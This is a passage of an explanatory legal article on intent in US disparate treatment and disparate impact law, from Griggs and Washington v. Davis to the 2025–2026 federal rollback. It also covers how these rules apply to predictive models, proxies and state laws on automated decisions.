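# Intent in disparate treatment and disparate impact law, and how it applies to automated decisions

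## The two kinds of discrimination and the place of intent in each

US federal law recognises two main theories of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating a person worse because of a trait the law protects, such as race, sex, age or disability. Lawyers often call it intentional discrimination. *Disparate impact* means harm to a protected group from a neutral practice that lacks an adequate justification, whatever the person who adopted the practice intended. An employer who refuses to hire women for a stockroom commits disparate treatment. *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) illustrates disparate impact with an employer who requires every stockroom worker to be at least six feet tall. The employer may only want workers who can reach the top shelves, but the rule excludes far more women than men, so the employer may have to justify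 it.

The difference matters a great deal for automated decisions, those that software makes or largely determines, such as screening résumés, approving credit or scoring tenants. Software has no motives, and the people who build or buy it may never have thought about race or sex, so whether anyone can challenge the results often depends on whether the claim requires proof of intent. The law on when intent must be proved grew out of disputes over diplomas and paper tests.

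### Griggs and the diploma rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the Supreme Court first read it to cover unintended effects. Duke Power's generating plant in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees. Fourteen were Black, and 13 of them sued. Until 1965 the company had openly confined Black workers to its Labor Department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the four departments reserved for white workers.

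In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma for new hires in every department except Labor, and for some transfers between the better departments. When it stopped confining Black workers to Labor in 1965, it extended the diploma rule to anyone who wanted to transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees who wanted jobs outside Labor. A few months later it let existing employees without a diploma qualify for the better jobs by passing the Wonderlic test, a purported measure of general intelligence, and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

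The Court's figures on race came from outside the plant. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. These figures are indirect evidence about Duke Power's workforce, but the appeals judges had already agreed that white workers did far better on the company's requirements.

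Both lower courts found no discriminatory intent behind Duke Power's diploma and test requirements. The trial court held that the company's open discrimination had ended and that Title VII did not cover its lingering effects. The Court of Appeals disagreed on that point and granted some of the workers relief. But on the central question of whether the requirements were lawful, it looked to the employer's subjective intent. Because it found that Duke Power had adopted the requirements without a racial purpose and applied them equally to white and Black workers, it concluded that Title VII allowed them.

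Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for all eight justices who took part, reversed. He did not dispute the finding about intent, but held that it did not make the requirements lawful, because Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Black workers in North Carolina had received an inferior education in segregated schools, so rules that rewarded schooling also put them at a disadvantage at work. An employer could keep a practice that excluded Black workers only by showing *business necessity*, meaning that the practice was job related and needed for the business.

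Duke Power could not show that its requirements were related to job performance. It had adopted both without any meaningful study of whether they predicted performance, and a vice president testified only that the company thought they would generally improve the workforce. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs satisfactorily and win promotions. From July 1965 to November 1966, people without diplomas made up nearly the same share of the white workers promoted as of the white workforce as a whole. Burger added that Title VII gives nobody a right to a job regardless of qualifications, and that it forbids preference for a minority as much as for a majority.

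The decision attracted little notice at first. *Toward a Definitive History of Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (Garrow, 2014) records that the *New York Times* gave it two sentences on page 21. When an interviewer asked Burger that summer for landmarks from his first two years on the Court, he mentioned it as a "sleeper".

### Washington v. Davis and the constitutional rule

Five years later the Court reached the opposite result on facts that look similar. Applicants to the District of Columbia police force had to score at least 40 out of 80 on Test 21, a civil-service examination of vocabulary, reading and comprehension. Black candidates failed at four times the rate of white candidates. Two rejected Black applicants challenged the test but did not claim that anyone had meant to exclude them. They sought judgment on constitutional grounds alone. The Court of Appeals applied the *Griggs* standard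 anyway and ruled for them.

The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that this was an error. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection restrains government, and Justice Byron White wrote that an official act does not violate it "solely because it has a racially disproportionate impact"; there must be a discriminatory purpose. Under this guarantee, White saw no difference between a Black candidate who failed Test 21 and a white candidate who failed it. He also worried that a constitutional rule based on effects might put many taxes, welfare rules and licensing requirements in doubt, because they burden poorer people more, and so burden the average Black person more than the more affluent white person. He wrote that any extension of the rule beyond the existing statutes should wait for legislation.

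Unequal effects still counted as evidence, because a judge may infer purpose from all the facts, including that a law bears harder on one race. White noted that the near-total exclusion of Black people from some juries was very hard to explain without a discriminatory purpose. The facts about the police force weighed against inferring such a purpose. Since August 1969, 44% of its recruits had been Black, roughly the Black share of people in their twenties in the recruiting area, and the force had actively sought Black officers.

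The Court in *Davis* also held that Test 21 satisfied standards similar to those of Title VII, because a study had linked scores to success in the police training course. The test would probably have survived under either body of law, so *Davis* is not an exact counterpart to *Griggs*. White's comparison of the two bodies of law is the part of the opinion that lasted. He explained that a Title VII claimant need not prove purpose, and an employer cannot answer merely by offering some rational basis for the practice, whereas a constitutional claim requires proof of purpose. The effects rule therefore depends on legislation and applies only to the extent that particular statutes provide.

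### The words of section 703

The statutory text offers some support to both sides of the argument. Section 703(a), in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), contains two prohibitions. Paragraph (1) forbids an employer to discharge, to refuse to hire or "otherwise to discriminate against any individual" in pay or conditions "because of" that individual's race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Paragraph (2) forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify" employees or applicants in any way that would "deprive or tend to deprive" a person of opportunities, or "otherwise adversely affect" their status as an employee, again "because of" one of those traits.

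To "adversely affect" someone is to produce a result, and it takes no particular state of mind. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*, relies on this wording as a strong sign that Congress meant to reach unjustified effects. The obstacle is "because of", which stands in both paragraphs. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), reads those two words as a requirement of motive: the employer must have acted on account of the trait. (The office, OLC for short, issues opinions that guide the executive branch but do not bind courts.)

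Burger's opinion in *Griggs* did little to resolve the difficulty. Morenoff (2026) correctly objects that it cited paragraph (2) only in a footnote, without explaining it. "Because of" can be read as referring to the cause of the worker's loss instead of the employer's motive. On that reading, a Black worker who has no diploma because of segregated schooling, and so loses a promotion that requires one, loses it because of race. Burger's remark that the gap in results appeared "directly traceable to race" fits that reading, though he never offered the remark as an interpretation of the paragraph.

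Burger spent far more time on section 703(h), which permits a "professionally developed ability test" so long as it is not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". Duke Power claimed its protection. The EEOC had interpreted the provision in 1966 as covering only job-related tests, and after reviewing the Senate debates, Burger concluded that this was what Congress wanted. The word "used", alongside "designed" and "intended", allowed that reading. Garrow quotes an early commentator who saw that the wording would let a court find discrimination even in the use of an unbiased test.

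### Wards Cove and the 1991 amendment

For twenty years, disparate impact in employment rested on judicial interpretation, so the Supreme Court could narrow it, and did in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). At two companies' salmon canneries in remote parts of Alaska, Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the canning lines, while white workers held most of the other jobs, nearly all of which paid more. The two workforces slept in separate dormitories and ate in separate mess halls. The lower courts had rejected the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving only the disparate impact claims.

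The Court of Appeals had found a *prima facie case*, the first showing a claimant must make before the defendant has to answer, just by comparing the racial make-up of the two sets of jobs. The justices held, five to four, that this was the wrong comparison. The racial make-up of cannery-line workers is little evidence of who is qualified to be an accountant or a boat captain, so the proper benchmark is generally the qualified labor market. The majority also required claimants to tie a disparity to a specific employment practice, and put the burden of persuasion on them throughout. The employer had only to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the claimant then had to convince the court that the justification failed. The majority feared that an easier route for claimants would push employers into racial quotas.

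After *Wards Cove*, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights recommended in 1990 that Congress pass, with changes, a bill to return the burden of persuasion to employers. That bill did not become law, but its successor, the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, did. In the Act, Congress declared that *Wards Cove* had weakened federal civil rights protections. One of the Act's stated purposes was to restore the concepts of business necessity and job-relatedness from *Griggs* and the other decisions before *Wards Cove*.

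The Act added section 703(k) to Title VII, which wrote disparate impact into the statute in three steps:

1. The claimant must identify a particular practice of the employer and show that it causes a disparate impact by race, sex or another listed trait.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing a *less discriminatory alternative*, another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity, which the employer refuses to adopt.

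Congress left part of *Wards Cove* in place. Claimants must still identify a particular practice, but if they can show that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the process as one practice. For the third step, Congress told courts to apply the law on alternative practices as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the decision.

The amendment also provides, in section 703(k)(2), that business necessity is not a defence to a claim of intentional discrimination. An employer who shows that a height rule is a business necessity may defeat a disparate impact claim, but that showing does not protect an employer who adopted the rule to keep women out. The remedies also differ. The Congressional Research Service notes that a Title VII claimant can recover damages for disparate treatment but not for disparate impact.

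### Two purposes for an effects rule

Supporters of liability without proof of intent have given it two purposes. One is to remove needless barriers. Burger wrote in *Griggs* that Congress wanted to end "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment". On this account, the employer's motive does not matter, since a diploma rule that does not measure ability to do the job keeps capable people out whether or not anybody wanted that.

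The other purpose of disparate impact law is to expose hidden intent. Few employers who mean to discriminate will admit it, and a practice that shuts out one group while doing nothing for the business invites suspicion. The Office of Legal Counsel treats disparate impact as a device to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, and would impose liability only where the disparity, under the circumstances, supports a strong inference of intent.

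The facts of *Griggs* can support either account. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights points out that Duke Power introduced its diploma rule the year after *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation, and its tests on the day Title VII took effect. Burger, however, took the company's offer to pay two-thirds of the tuition for employees' high school training as a sign that it did not intend to discriminate. The question of which purpose the law serves has become central to the dispute over whether liability without intent is constitutional.

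### Predictive models and proxies

Most of the automated decisions at issue here rest on a *predictive model*, a formula that software derives from past cases and applies to new ones. Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default. It gathers *training data*, the records of earlier borrowers. Each record contains *features*, the facts the model may use, such as income, years in the current job and postcode. It also contains the *target*, the outcome to be predicted, which here is whether the borrower defaulted. A learning algorithm adjusts the weight of each feature until the formula matches the recorded outcomes as closely as it can. The formula then gives each new applicant a *score*, such as an estimated 8% chance of default. The lender turns scores into decisions by setting a *cut-off*, for instance by refusing everyone above 10%.

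People make choices at every stage of building a model, and none of those choices need concern race. One is what the model should predict. A lender can use recorded defaults, but an employer looking for "good workers" has to use a substitute from its files, such as supervisors' ratings. If past supervisors rated one group unfairly low, a model that accurately predicts their ratings will also give that group unfairly low scores.

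Even with a sound target, a model can pick up group differences through a *proxy*, a feature that is not the protected trait but correlates with it. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts default without race as an input. It learns that people who shop at certain retailers, bank at certain institutions or live in certain census tracts default more often. Residential segregation, unequal inheritance and unequal access to mainstream credit have made all of these features correlate with race, so the model's scores also differ by race.

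In a hypothetical city, 5% of past borrowers in the northern district defaulted, compared with 15% in the southern district. Within each district, Black and white borrowers default at the same rate, but 80% of white applicants live in the north, compared with 20% of Black applicants. A model that uses only the district gives every northern applicant a risk score of 5% and every southern applicant 15%. If the lender approves only applicants with scores below 10%, it approves everyone in the north and no one in the south, and therefore 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. The expected default rate is 7% for white applicants and 13% for Black applicants. The gap in approvals is sixty percentage points, while the gap in risk is only six, because the cut-off turns a graded score into a yes or a no.

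Nobody in this example chose the racial result, and any two applicants from the same district get the same answer. Deleting the district from the data might not help much if the data also includes where people shop and bank. Banks and colleagues argue that large datasets contain countless variables linked to race, some too subtly for a person to notice or list, and that the problem will grow as models learn from images, audio and video as well as text.

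If disparate impact law is meant to remove needless barriers, a claim can proceed even if the lender had no discriminatory motive, and the dispute will be about whether the model is justified. If the law is meant to expose hidden intent, a claimant needs some reason to suspect that the people who chose the model's features, target or cut-off intended to discriminate.

Duke Power's diploma rule was a crude screen of this sort, with a single feature that correlated with race because schools had been segregated. The company lost because it had never checked whether having a diploma was related to job performance. Developers of predictive models have usually checked their scores against some recorded outcome, so the argument tends to shift to whether that outcome fairly measures what the job or loan requires.

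## Which laws reach unintended effects, and who can enforce them

An employer or lender has to justify its model's unintended effects only if the law governing the decision covers them. No single federal statute does this for every field, because Congress legislated field by field, used different wording each time, and left some questions to courts and agencies. The same scoring formula can therefore be open to challenge for its unintended effects when a landlord uses it but not when a car lender does.

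| Field | Main law | Do effects alone suffice? | Authority | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII | Yes | Section 703(k), added in 1991 | Workers and applicants, after filing a charge with the EEOC; the EEOC; the Justice Department against state and local employers |
| Age, in employment | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Yes for employees; courts disagree about applicants | Supreme Court, 2005 | Workers, after filing a charge; the EEOC |
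| Disability | Americans with Disabilities Act | Yes | The statute's own text | In employment, as under Title VII; elsewhere, individuals and the Justice Department |
| Housing, including home loans | Fair Housing Act | Yes | Supreme Court, 2015 | Anyone injured, directly in court or through the housing department; the Justice Department |
| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Disputed | A regulation allowed it from 1977 to July 2026; the Supreme Court has never ruled | Applicants; federal lending regulators; the Justice Department |
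| Federally funded programmes | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Not in private suits | Supreme Court, 2001; agency regulations went further, but several agencies have repealed theirs | Individuals, for intentional discrimination only; the agency that provides the money |
| Contracts | Section 1981 | No | Supreme Court, 1982 | Anyone denied a contract because of race, directly in court |
| Government action | The Constitution's equal protection guarantee | No | *Washington v. Davis*, 1976 | Anyone the action harms |

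More than one of these laws can apply to the same employer or lender. A city that screens police recruits must obey both Title VII and the Constitution, so a rejected recruit who cannot prove discriminatory purpose may still have a claim under Title VII. Mortgage lenders must follow both housing and credit law, because the Fair Housing Act covers the financing of dwellings as well as their sale and rental, as the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) notes in a proposed rule. For a company that lends for cars or small businesses, the credit statute is the only law in the table that might reach unintended effects.

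The legal source of each effects rule has mattered a great deal since 2025, because a president can direct agencies to repeal a regulation but cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court.

### Employment, age and disability

Title VII and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) both contain an effects rule in their text. Under the ADA, a hiring criterion is discriminatory if it tends to exclude "an individual with a disability", unless the employer can justify it. Suppose an employer rejects a woman with a speech impairment because an automated interview tool gave her a low score. Because the rule covers the exclusion of "an individual", she can arguably challenge the criterion for excluding her, without first collecting pass rates for everyone with a similar impairment.

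The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which protects people aged 40 and over, has no counterpart to section 703(k), but it shares Title VII's phrase "otherwise adversely affect". In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), older police officers in Jackson, Mississippi, challenged a pay plan that gave proportionately larger raises to officers with less than five years' service. The Supreme Court held that the Act allows disparate impact claims, but ruled against the officers because the city had wanted to bring junior salaries up to those of nearby forces, and the Act permits decisions based on "reasonable factors other than age". That defence is much easier to meet than business necessity. In 1991 Congress reversed parts of *Wards Cove* for Title VII but not for the age statute, so the stricter rules of that case still apply to age claims.

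Job applicants may be unable to bring age impact claims at all, which is the more pressing issue for hiring software. Title VII's paragraph on limiting and classifying people mentions "employees or applicants for employment", but Congress added the applicants only in 1972, and the matching paragraph of the age statute still mentions only employees. The full benches of two federal appeals courts, the Eleventh Circuit in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2016) and the Seventh Circuit in *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp.* (2019), concluded from this difference that applicants have no such claim. Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer, had applied for a job open only to people with no more than seven years' experience.

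A federal trial court in California allowed job applicants' claims in *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2017). Supporters of the ruling point out that the paragraph protects "any individual" from losing employment opportunities, and that Congress passed the Act largely because older people could not find work. They can also cite *Griggs*, which read Title VII's paragraph to cover unintended effects at a time when that paragraph also mentioned only employees. *Griggs* is weaker support than it looks, because the workers in that case already had jobs at Duke Power and wanted transfers.

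Because the courts disagree, an older applicant rejected by a résumé screener in Illinois, Florida, Georgia or another state in the Seventh or Eleventh Circuit must prove intent or turn to state law. *Mobley v. Workday*, in which applicants bring age and other claims over hiring software, is before the California court that decided *Rabin*.

### Housing and the test for other statutes

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 does not mention disparate impact either. A Dallas non-profit, the Inclusive Communities Project, accused Texas officials of granting too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Act covers disparate impact, but limited such claims.

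Under the Act's main prohibition, a landlord may not refuse to rent, "or otherwise make unavailable or deny", a dwelling because of race or another listed trait. The majority relied on the quoted phrase because, like "adversely affect" in Title VII, it describes a result. From this and the earlier cases, the Court concluded that a discrimination statute covers effects if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's state of mind, and if that reading fits the statute's purpose.

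### Credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) forbids creditors to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex, age and other traits, and it has no phrase like "otherwise make unavailable". The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) applied the *Inclusive Communities* test and concluded that ECOA covers only intentional discrimination. The office reasoned that a person ordinarily discriminates by noticing a difference and acting on it, so a creditor who gave no thought to race has not acted on the basis of race. It also observed that the Supreme Court had found an effects rule in Title VII, the age statute and the Fair Housing Act partly because each contained a closing phrase about results.

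The argument that ECOA covers unintended effects relies mainly on history. In 1977 the Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the regulations under ECOA, interpreted the Act this way based on the legislative history of amendments that Congress had passed the year before. Some lower courts agreed, though often by citing the regulation or the same history instead of examining the text. In 2018 OLC itself advised the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is now responsible for the regulations, that the interpretation was reasonable.

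OLC says it changed its position because courts now review agency interpretations differently. In 2018, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, so OLC only had to decide whether this one was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and courts now look for the best reading. OLC has the better argument on the wording alone, but without deference, no court has to accept the government's new interpretation.

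Even on OLC's reading, a creditor discriminates intentionally if it chooses a neutral feature because it expects the feature to track a protected trait. That reading does not cover the lender in the previous section's example, who used a borrower's district only because the district predicted default.

### Federally funded programmes, contracts and government action

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, such as schools, hospitals and transit systems. For decades, agency regulations under Title VI also barred practices with discriminatory effects. Martha Sandoval used one of these regulations to challenge Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English.

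In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that private individuals cannot sue to enforce regulations that also prohibit unintended discriminatory effects. The majority assumed that the regulations were valid without deciding the point, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the question is still open. After *Sandoval*, the rule against unintended effects in federally funded programmes existed only in regulations, and only the agencies could enforce it.

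Section 1981 dates from 1866 and gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts as white citizens have. It applies to jobs, loans and leases, and a claimant can go straight to court without filing a charge at the EEOC. But it covers only discrimination based on race or ancestry, and in *General Building Contractors Association v. Pennsylvania* (1982) the Supreme Court held that claimants must prove the discrimination was purposeful. Since *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), they must also show that the defendant would have acted differently but for race.

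The Constitution also requires claimants to prove a discriminatory purpose when they challenge government decisions, such as a welfare agency's use of software to flag suspected fraud. If a statute that covers unintended effects also applies, the claimant will usually do better to rely on the statute.

### What a successful claimant recovers

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 added two kinds of damages to Title VII, both available only for intentional discrimination. *Compensatory damages* cover harms such as emotional distress, and *punitive damages* punish the defendant. A claimant who proves only disparate impact can get the job or promotion, back pay, legal fees and a court order against the practice. Only claimants seeking the damages have a right to a jury trial, so a judge alone decides a case that rests on impact.

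The Act caps the total of compensatory and punitive damages at $50,000 for employers with 15 to 100 employees, rising with employer size to $300,000 for those with more than 500. Back pay does not count toward the cap. Section 1981 has no cap, which is a good reason to add it to a claim of intentional race discrimination.

Suppose a large company's screening software rejects a qualified Black applicant for a job that pays $60,000 a year, and the applicant takes six months to find another at the same salary. If the company loses on disparate impact, it owes about $30,000 in lost pay, and a judge may order it to offer the job. If the applicant proves that the company meant to exclude Black candidates, Title VII allows up to $300,000 more, and section 1981 has no such limit. Back pay for one person is modest, but a screener may reject thousands of people, and the company may owe many of them.

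Other statutes limit damages differently. A successful age claimant can get back pay, doubled if the violation was wilful, but nothing for distress. The Fair Housing Act allows actual and punitive damages and does not exclude impact claims, although punitive damages require proof of something worse than an unintended effect. ECOA allows actual damages, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000 for an individual. In a class action, the limit on punitive damages is $500,000 or 1% of the creditor's net worth, whichever is lower.

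### The federal withdrawal

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. It sets a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directs agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. According to Banks and colleagues, it also directs them to reconsider pending proceedings and court settlements that rely on disparate impact. The order also revoked presidential approval of certain effects regulations. Agencies had earlier warned landlords, lenders and employers that they could be liable for the disparate impact of their software. By July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, that guidance was no longer on agency websites.

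Enforcement slowed before the regulations changed. In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close charges based only on disparate impact. That month, HUD announced that it would prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed the effects provisions in its Title VI regulations. AJJCS's *DOJ Final Rule Eliminating Disparate Impact Liability* (2025), a briefing for housing providers, explains that the rule removed a broad ban on policies that "have the effect" of discriminating. Because of *Sandoval*, private claimants could not sue over such effects under Title VI in the department's place. When an agency deletes its effects rule under Title VI, the people and organisations it funds no longer have a duty under its regulations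 to avoid discriminatory effects.

HUD was more cautious in January 2026, when it proposed to repeal its disparate impact rule. The rule defines a discriminatory effect, describes what can justify one and assigns the burdens of proof. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) points out that HUD argued for letting courts decide how effects claims work and did not call the claims invalid. The rule stays in force until HUD issues a final repeal. Even then, *Inclusive Communities* would stand, so tenants could still sue, but courts would have to work out the details from precedent.

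The CFPB's change to credit law went much further. On 22 April 2026 it published a rule amending Regulation B, which implements ECOA. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and stops lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes. It took effect on 21 July 2026.

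Two groups of plaintiffs have sued over the revised ECOA rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another advocacy group and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first suit in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) says the plaintiffs help lenders find and reduce bias in machine-learning credit models, so the rule also threatens part of their business. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. In a later report, Consumer Finance Monitor expects an appeal whoever wins and thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second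 suit in Massachusetts on 29 October.

A rejected borrower can still bring an effects claim under ECOA and ask a court to hold that Regulation B is wrong. But ECOA protects creditors who act in good faith in conformity with an official regulation, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. Lenders will argue that this covers everything they did while the new rule was in force. It is less clear that a lender acts "in conformity" with a regulation that merely declines to impose a duty. Because borrowers have five years to bring most ECOA claims, a cautious lender has some reason to keep testing its models.

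Federal action against disparate impact rules sped up in June 2026. On 9 June, OLC concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact under Title VII are unconstitutional, as the Justice Department announced. The next day, the Transportation Department said it was repealing its effects provisions and would take no action on disparate impact, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). OLC issued its opinion on credit on 12 June. On 24 July, the Department of Health and Human Services removed its own Title VI effects provisions immediately, without asking for public comment, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports.

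The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had asked OLC for the credit opinion, acted on it in August. Berry (2026) reported the decision on 7 August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the agency commits to bringing no more disparate impact claims in any context. It had previously brought them under ECOA and under section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair business practices. A majority of commissioners first used section 5 this way in October 2022, in a settlement with a car dealer. The FTC now believes it had no authority to bring either kind of claim. It will still pursue intentional discrimination under ECOA.

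The EEOC can withdraw the guidance that employers use to comply with section 703(k), but it cannot repeal the section itself. By October 2026 it had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on employee selection, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Those guidelines contain the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb under which a group's selection rate is suspect if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. White House review is an early stage, and the proposal does not change the guidelines on its own.

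On 28 October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, effective immediately. Employers who use automated background checks had relied on it to judge when a criminal record could justify rejecting an applicant. The commission said employers need not abandon lawful practices adopted in response to the guidance.

The EEOC also plans to stop collecting the figures that show disparities. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, have had to report each year the number of workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories. On 21 July 2026 the commissioners voted two to one to propose ending these reports (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The majority argued that the EEOC can investigate without the reports and that they tempt employers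 to correct imbalances by race or sex. Kalpana Kotagal, who dissented, said the agency was "kneecapping its ability to protect workers".

The reports are an imprecise way to judge screening software. They cover a company's employees, not the applicants its software rejected, and they group jobs into ten categories, which hides a lot of detail. But they give outsiders a reason to ask questions, and a rejected applicant usually has no other evidence.

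### State law

State discrimination laws do not depend on federal agencies, and several states have strengthened theirs. On 19 December 2025, New York amended its Human Rights Law to expressly recognise disparate impact claims in employment. Hall notes in *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* that New York courts had already largely accepted such claims. The amendment covers any practice that "actually or predictably results in a disparate impact". The word "predictably" could matter for software, because an employer can often estimate a tool's selection rates before using it on real applicants. An employer can defend the tool by showing that it is job related and necessary, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve the same need.

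New York City separately requires employers to commission and publish a bias audit before they rely heavily on automated hiring tools, but it does not require them to act on the results. Hall warns that a claimant could use an unfavorable audit as evidence of disparate impact, so an employer that publishes one and changes nothing risks a claim under state law.

Other states have written rules specifically for automated decisions:

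- **California.** Regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law, including its effects rule, to automated decision systems. Employers must keep the related data for four years. Evidence that an employer tested its system for bias, or failed to, can count in a case.
- **New Jersey.** In December 2025 the state's civil rights agency adopted detailed disparate impact rules for employment, housing, lending and other fields. They cover automated tools.
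- **Illinois.** Since January 2026 an employer violates the state's Human Rights Act if it uses AI in hiring, promotion or similar decisions with a discriminatory effect. The law also forbids using postcodes as a proxy for a protected trait, and requires employers to tell people when they use AI for these purposes.
- **Colorado.** A 2024 act set out a duty of reasonable care for companies that build or use high-risk AI systems, to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. In 2025 the legislature postponed it from February to 30 June 2026 amid pressure for a narrower law, so a company needs to check for later amendments.

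The Illinois ban on zip codes would apply to an employer that used location as a stand-in for race. It would probably be less effective against a model that reconstructs the same pattern from where people bank and shop. A claimant challenging that model would turn to the general rule against discriminatory effects.

In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York, published joint guidance to counter the federal position. In the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, they maintain that disparate impact liability is constitutional and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite the statutes that establish it. The guidance creates no new duties, but companies can take it as a warning that these states intend to keep enforcing their existing rules.

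The federal government has looked for ways to override state law. Executive Order 14281 directed officials to explore whether federal law pre-empts (displaces) state disparate impact rules. A December 2025 order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and criticised Colorado's act by name. *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026) reports advocates' fears that federal policy will make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory AI.

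An executive order cannot displace a state statute by itself. The government needs an act of Congress, a valid regulation or a court ruling that state and federal law conflict. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Title VII preserves state employment law except where the state law would require or permit something Title VII forbids. Opponents of state disparate impact rules could use that exception to argue that the rules push employers into preferring people by race, and so require disparate treatment. A court would have to accept that the rules push employers this way, a premise OLC also advances against the EEOC's guidelines.

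The FTC acknowledges that its policy statement does not pre-empt state or local law, but says that obeying those laws will not necessarily protect a company from federal action. If a lender changes its model to reduce a racial gap and comply with state law, a federal agency could therefore ask whether it used race to do so.

### Claims without the agencies

An agency's decision to stop enforcing a disparate impact rule does not bind private claimants. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) notes that OLC's Title VII opinion leaves workers free to bring disparate impact claims. They still have to file a charge with the EEOC first, but if the EEOC closes it, they can go to court without the agency. Tenants and mortgage applicants can sue without involving an agency.

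Losing the agencies' help makes cases about software much harder to bring. A person rejected by a model sees only their own rejection, and often doesn't learn that software made the decision. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues. A private claimant normally gets them only after filing a complaint detailed enough to survive a motion to dismiss, and must also pay for statistical experts. State attorneys general can use their investigative powers to fill some of this gap, but only for people in their states.

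The gap is widest where the federal effects rule existed only in regulations. Suppose a federally funded transit authority uses software to decide which bus routes to cut, and the cuts fall mainly on Black neighbourhoods. Before June 2026, residents could complain to the Transportation Department, which could threaten the authority's funding. Now they must prove that officials intended the result, or find a state law that covers unintended effects.

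## How to prove disparate treatment when software makes the decision

A claimant has to prove disparate treatment where the law does not prohibit disparate impact, or to get compensatory and punitive damages under Title VII. Courts developed the ways of proving it in cases about employers, legislators and zoning boards, whose reasons a judge could look for. When software makes the decision, it is often unclear whose reasons a judge should look for, or whether anyone had reasons for that decision.

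### What counts as intent

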